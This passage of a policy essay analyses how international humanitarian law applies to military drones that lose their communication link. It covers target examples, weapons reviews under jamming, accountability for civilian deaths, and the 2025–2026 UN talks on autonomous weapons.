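An army ammunition depot in open desert doesn't move, and people have already chosen it as the target, so the drone only has to find it. Under the ICRC's definition, onboard navigation or locking on to such a target doesn't make a weapon autonomous, so the ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons wouldn't apply. The ordinary law of war still applies, and someone needs to check shortly before launch that no herders have camped against the fence. For a fuel depot that the army rents from a private company, someone would also need to check that the lease hasn't ended.

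The last target is a pickup truck that fighters have parked in a town. Half an hour later the fighters may have left, their neighbours may be using the truck, and the drone may find three others of the same model. Whoever plans the attack can't verify which truck the drone will hit or who will be inside.

| Target | Article 57 today | Treaty proposed by the ICRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Limits set in advance |
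|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate at sea | Probably lawful with good information about other ships | Allowed only if civilians are absent and self-destruction can replace supervision | Probably unacceptable, since software picks the ship | Acceptable |
| Ammunition depot in the desert | Lawful after a recent check | Outside the restrictions, because people chose the target | Acceptable after a last human confirmation | Acceptable |
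| Pickup truck in a town | Almost certainly unlawful | Prohibited | Unacceptable | Unacceptable unless software can reliably pick out the truck and recognise civilians |

The dispute over supervision matters most at sea. Nearly everyone would allow the attack on the depot, and even someone who accepts Heller's forecast would have trouble defending the attack in the town with present software. Lawyers disagree about the frigate because the danger to civilians is fairly low but no person sees the ship before the drone attacks it. They would disagree in the same way about a tank in a town whose residents have left.

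### Weapons reviews and jamming

Legal reviews should reveal some of these problems before a weapon reaches a unit. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Some states outside the treaty, including the United States, also review their weapons, but few states publish the results.

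Article 36 doesn't specify how reviewers should test a weapon. The argument for testing under jamming is that reviewers have to consider how a force expects to use the weapon, and in Ukraine losing the link is part of ordinary use. If a drone needs approval while connected but searches for its own targets when disconnected, a review that examined only its connected behavior would miss the more dangerous mode.

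A useful test would cut the link at several points in an attack. It would also cut the video while leaving the commands intact, a failure that a simple timer doesn't detect. Testers could restore the link after ten minutes to see whether the drone acts on an old approval. They could also feed the drone a false position to see whether it notices that it has left its permitted area.

Such testing takes many flights. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone breaks its limits in fewer than 1 in 100 flights, testers need 299 flights without a single failure:

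0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so 299 perfect flights over a field give little evidence of how the drone would perform in a street. Testers also can't reproduce every jammer, and an army at war may not want to wait for the results. These are good reasons to restrict a weapon to the conditions its makers have tested, but poor reasons to skip the test, particularly as testers can fly the same drone repeatedly without a warhead.

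A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) spent three years working under the CCW on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for legal reviews, realistic simulations and a fresh review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. A software update that made a drone search instead of return after losing its link should therefore trigger a new review, even if the drone looked the same.

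By July 2026 a later draft required testing in "realistic and variable" operational environments, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That wording seems to cover jamming. The same draft required weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, but negotiators dropped both terms in the final negotiations in September.

### Who answers for harm after the link is lost

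Suppose an operator marks a military truck as the target, the link fails, and the drone locks onto a bus instead, killing twelve passengers. Several people made decisions that led to these deaths, but none of them chose to attack the bus.

The operator may have marked the truck badly, or marked it correctly and had no way of knowing what followed. The commander may have allowed 90-second locks on a busy street despite reports that the locks often slipped. A manufacturer may have concealed test failures, or an official may have approved the drone without a review. An investigator needs to find out what each of them knew at the time.

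Criminal law covers only some of these failures. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) held in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians but negligence could not. The commander who ignored the reports might be reckless. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which would make that commander harder to convict there. If everyone acted carefully and the lock slipped for a reason nobody could have foreseen, probably nobody committed a crime.

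Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Nathan Wood replies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Responsibility Gaps* (2023) that critics often treat this as a problem with all autonomous weapons, although these weapons differ widely. His point seems right for weapons that lose their communication link. When a drone finishes an attack on a truck that somebody marked 20 seconds earlier, it is usually possible to trace who decided what. It is much harder when a drone has searched a town for an hour using software from three suppliers.

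The state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. State responsibility still requires a breach of the law, so if the deaths on the bus resulted from a reasonable mistake in a lawful attack, the families may have no legal claim. Some governments make voluntary payments.

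Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" attacks, and a company engineer who slows a satellite link during an attack does neither. Other law might apply to the company, but the commander would remain responsible for the decision to launch the attack.

A lost link can also deprive investigators of evidence, because the last minutes of video may exist only on the drone, which explodes. They would then depend on the last picture received, the time of the approval and the record of when the link failed. The GGE's December draft called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents and for training so that people understand a weapon's limitations. It also stated that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. Forces that want to show they acted lawfully have their own reason to keep the images, approval times and link records at the ground station.

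### The UN negotiations

The GGE's December draft said that autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with international law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The weapon should also allow deactivation in time "and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

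The draft's "and/or" would let a state comply without any communication link. A drone that nobody could contact might pass if it destroyed itself after 20 minutes, even though it could kill the wrong people before then. The draft contained no separate duty to supervise a weapon continuously or to intervene during an attack. One delegation in the talks wanted to prohibit weapons that don't allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

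The definition in the text may matter as much for lost links as the rule on deactivation. According to the UN transcript, the Dutch chair recorded shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that normally requests approval but can choose its own targets when the link fails would therefore count as autonomous. America's Directive 3000.09 has a similar effect because it takes into account every mode in which a weapon is meant to operate.

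The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group" that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a swarm that may attack any tank in an area, but apparently not one that finishes an attack on the tanks its commander picked out. In the earlier example, where the tank formation scatters before the drones arrive, the definition could come to cover the swarm if it can no longer tell those tanks from others.

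The final text was weaker than many states wanted. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement and that the text is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of the reference to traceability matters because traceable systems make it easier to reconstruct an attack after a link has failed.

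Neither Human Rights Watch's list of cuts nor the chair's later summary mentions deactivation, so they don't show whether the December wording survived. The July draft had already lost a restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for it to be restored, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. With a weak link, operators may be unable to update the weapon after the soldiers get off.

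The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had urged it to give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but it did not. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

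Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The ICRC said 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October. According to Anews, that resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", a term that could include a non-binding agreement.

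The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a treaty. Cyprus Mail reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out several of the forces most likely to send such weapons into heavy jamming.
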